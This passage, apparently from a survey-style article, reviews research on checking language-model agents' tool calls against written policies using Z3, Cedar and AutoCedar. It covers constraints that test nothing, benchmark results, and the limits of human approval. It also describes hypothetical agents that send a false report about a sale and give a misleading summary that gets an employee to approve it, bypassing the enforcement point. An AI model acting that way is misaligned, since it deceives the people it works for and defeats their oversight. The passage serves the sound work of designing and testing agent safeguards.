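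In *An Empirical Study Assessing Software Modeling in Alloy* (2023), Mansoor, Bagheri and colleagues gave 30 people three faulty Alloy descriptions to repair. The 13 with more experience were 54% more accurate than the 17 novices. But participants at every level struggled to complete a description from a written specification, and they did not use Alloy's analyzer to improve their work. The study required little experience to count as "more experienced", so it gives little information about experts.

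Sometimes a specification is wrong because the English requirement is ambiguous. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) used Alloy4Fun exercises to evaluate a check in which a language model writes test cases from the requirement and the engineer runs them against the formula. The requirement "A professor cannot teach colleagues" had the most wrong specifications, which can be a sign of ambiguity as well as difficulty, according to the paper. The office assistant's email rule also depends on the word "colleagues", which may or may not include a contractor with a company address. A manager can judge a concrete message to a contractor more easily than a formula, but only if a test case includes one.

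### Turning written policies into rules

Most companies already have written policies, and several groups have used language models to turn such text into rules. In Winston, Winston and Just (2026), in *Solver-Aided Verification of Policy Compliance in Tool-Augmented LLM Agents*, the text was a 1,242-word policy for an airline's customer service agent. The researchers wanted constraints that the SMT solver Z3 could check before each tool call, and they tried four ways of writing them:

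- A language model wrote the constraints directly, but the code was full of errors.
- The language model repaired its code using Z3's error messages. The result ran but omitted many rules.
- An automated reasoning service from AWS produced about 600 lines, which covered about 95% of the policy according to a language model acting as judge.
- The researchers added their own prompts to the AWS service, then reviewed and corrected the result by hand.

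The third version still got cancellations wrong. It contained a rule of this form:

booked within 24 hours ⇒ cancellation allowed

This doesn't forbid any cancellation. The enforcement point allows a call if some assignment of the unknown values satisfies all the constraints, so Z3 could set "cancellation allowed" to true for a booking made a month ago. A human reader assumes that the policy lists the only grounds for cancelling, which requires a stronger formula:

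cancellation allowed ⇔ (booked within 24 hours, or another listed ground applies)

With the hand-corrected constraints, the share of data-changing calls that were invalid fell from about half to 29%. The agent also made fewer correct changes, but its overall success rate rose slightly. The researchers had found some of the loose rules by running the same benchmark, so the results may somewhat overstate the benefit. Even so, 29% is high for a system that checks calls with a solver. A language model extracts the facts that Z3 needs from the conversation, so a wrong fact can let an invalid call through, as in ActGov. Winston and colleagues conclude that confirming the constraints are complete requires manual review.

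Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026), in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, automated more of this work. A language model turns an agent's instructions, tool descriptions and written policies into Cedar. Cedar's tools reject drafts with syntax errors, contradictions or rules that can never apply, and a second language model judges whether each draft has the right meaning. The first model revises its draft until it passes both checks. No person has to approve the meaning, although security engineers can read the finished rules.

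The researchers applied this to the medical records assistant, using Hong and colleagues' written policy. Some of the resulting rules test something much narrower than the original requirement.

| Written requirement | What the rule tests | What it lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Use health information only for patient care | The call gives its purpose as "patient care" | Any search for which the language model enters those words |
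| Retrieve only what is needed | The query asks for at most 50 records | Fifty records that nobody needs |
| The user confirms an allergy review before a prescription | An earlier message matches a pattern of words such as "checked" or "none" | Possibly a message about something else |

The pipeline left out requirements that depend on judging what the agent writes, such as not pasting full records verbatim.

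Mondl and colleagues tested the rules by replaying recorded runs of the agent. The rules blocked 352 of the 358 runs that tried to change a record. The researchers present this as broad coverage of the policy, but a rule that denied every change would have blocked all 358. Many of the blocks came from a requirement that the user confirm each change. A live agent could have asked for confirmation and tried again, but a replay doesn't allow this, so the experiment doesn't measure how much useful work the agent could still do under the rules.

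AutoCedar puts the review before the policy. Two members of the group that compared altered Amazon policies helped develop it, and it appears in Vatsa, Shome and colleagues (2026), in *AUTOCEDAR*. A language model breaks a document into small pieces, each of which expresses one requirement as a short Cedar condition. A reviewer sees each piece in plain English beside its source sentence and approves or rejects it. From the approved pieces, an ordinary program calculates two limits for each action: a floor, which contains every request the policy must allow, and a ceiling, which contains every request it may allow. A language model then writes the full policy, and a solver checks that

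floor ⊆ requests the policy allows ⊆ ceiling

If a check fails, the language model learns whether to tighten or loosen the policy, but it cannot change the limits.

Two features of AutoCedar address these faults. When a document doesn't make clear whether its list of permitted cases is complete, AutoCedar asks the reviewer. The same question would have exposed the fault in the airline's cancellation rule. AutoCedar also rejects any piece that allows every request or none, which catches some rules that test nothing.

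The reviewer remains essential. In one example, a musician lets her band members download tracks from her new album. If the only test is whether a user's role is "band member", members of any other band can download the tracks too. No later check can detect this error, because those checks all use the same vocabulary.

Vatsa and colleagues tested AutoCedar on 200 requirements for which they had a correct policy. It produced an equivalent policy in 178 cases, compared with 132 when the same language model wrote the policy directly. All 197 policies it completed passed their checks, but 19 were wrong because the limits they were checked against were wrong. In 17 of those cases, the floor required the policy to allow something that the correct policy denies. All 19 errors came from translating the prose requirements into limits, not from the solver. A language model had written the requirements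 from structured specifications, so they were more explicit than most company documents. The reviewer can be a person or another language model, but the researchers have not yet evaluated AutoCedar with human review.

### Harm that depends on meaning

A sceptic could still argue that rules over tool calls miss much of what matters. Suppose an employee asks the office assistant to update a colleague on a sale. The assistant writes that the customer has agreed to the price, although the customer only promised to think about it. The policy allows the call because the recipient is a colleague and the text is not confidential, and the colleague ships the goods after reading the message.

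A rule sees only certain features of a call, such as the recipient and the labels on the text. Let f(a) be the features of call a. A true message a and a false message b can have the same features, and then the rule has to treat them alike:

f(a) = f(b) ⇒ decision(a) = decision(b)

Adding the full text to the features would distinguish the two messages, but it would not show which one is true, because that depends on what the customer wrote and meant.

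The way researchers test agents gives the sceptic some support. Of the 80 agent safety and security benchmarks that Hong and colleagues reviewed, 49 had no written requirements and another 19 had only general goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe". In one benchmark for sales software, two nearly identical questions about whether a lead qualifies have opposite expected answers, one of them a refusal on privacy grounds. Hong and colleagues could not find a single requirement that fit both.

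The researchers conclude instead that developers could write far more precise requirements if they tried, at least for agents with a narrow job. All five benchmarks with precise rules for the whole agent were for agents like these. The researchers then sorted the requirements in three narrow domains by whether ordinary code could enforce them.

| Agent | Enforceable by code |
|---|---|
| Customer service | 42 of 51 |
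| In-car voice assistant | 17 of 18 |
| Medical records assistant | 34 of 57 |

Overall, code could enforce 93 of 126 requirements (74%), and 88 of the 93 needed only simple checks, such as comparing a tool's arguments with a database. Enforcing them did not reduce the number of tasks the agents completed. The other 33 requirements concerned tone, invented information, the order of a conversation, or common sense. The percentage counts each requirement equally, but a false statement about a patient may do more harm than several badly formatted records.

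### How far narrow agents and human approval help

Doshi and colleagues also favor task-specific agents, because it is hard to state precise requirements for an agent that can do anything. But the medical records assistant is also narrow, with a fixed set of tools, and 40% of its requirements could not be enforced in code. A narrow job helps most when it removes free text. If the calendar agent fills in a fixed notice with the event's title and new time, an enforcement point can check the emailed time against the calendar and catch the false notice about 4 PM as an ordinary rule violation. However, the agent then can't negotiate a new time by email, where Doshi and colleagues expected its flexibility to be useful.

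A developer can also make a requirement enforceable by giving up some of its meaning. The airline's agent must not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it. Hong and colleagues suggest blocking the compensation tool until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". The tool would stay blocked for a customer who writes "I want something for the six hours I lost". Hong and colleagues present this as a trade-off for the developer, who could instead have a second language model judge the request, but without any guarantee.

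Human approval can cover some of what remains. The office assistant could send fixed notices by itself and show the employee any other message before it goes out. To limit the number of prompts, Doshi and colleagues would ask the user only when a decision could lead to an actual loss. Employees are well placed to catch a problem with tone or a private detail they recognize, but an employee who hasn't read the customer's email has no reason to object to the false report about the sale.

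The employee may also be relying on the assistant's summary of that email. The summary appears in the chat without a tool call, so the enforcement point never checks it. A misleading summary can persuade the employee to approve the message even when every approval rule is followed.
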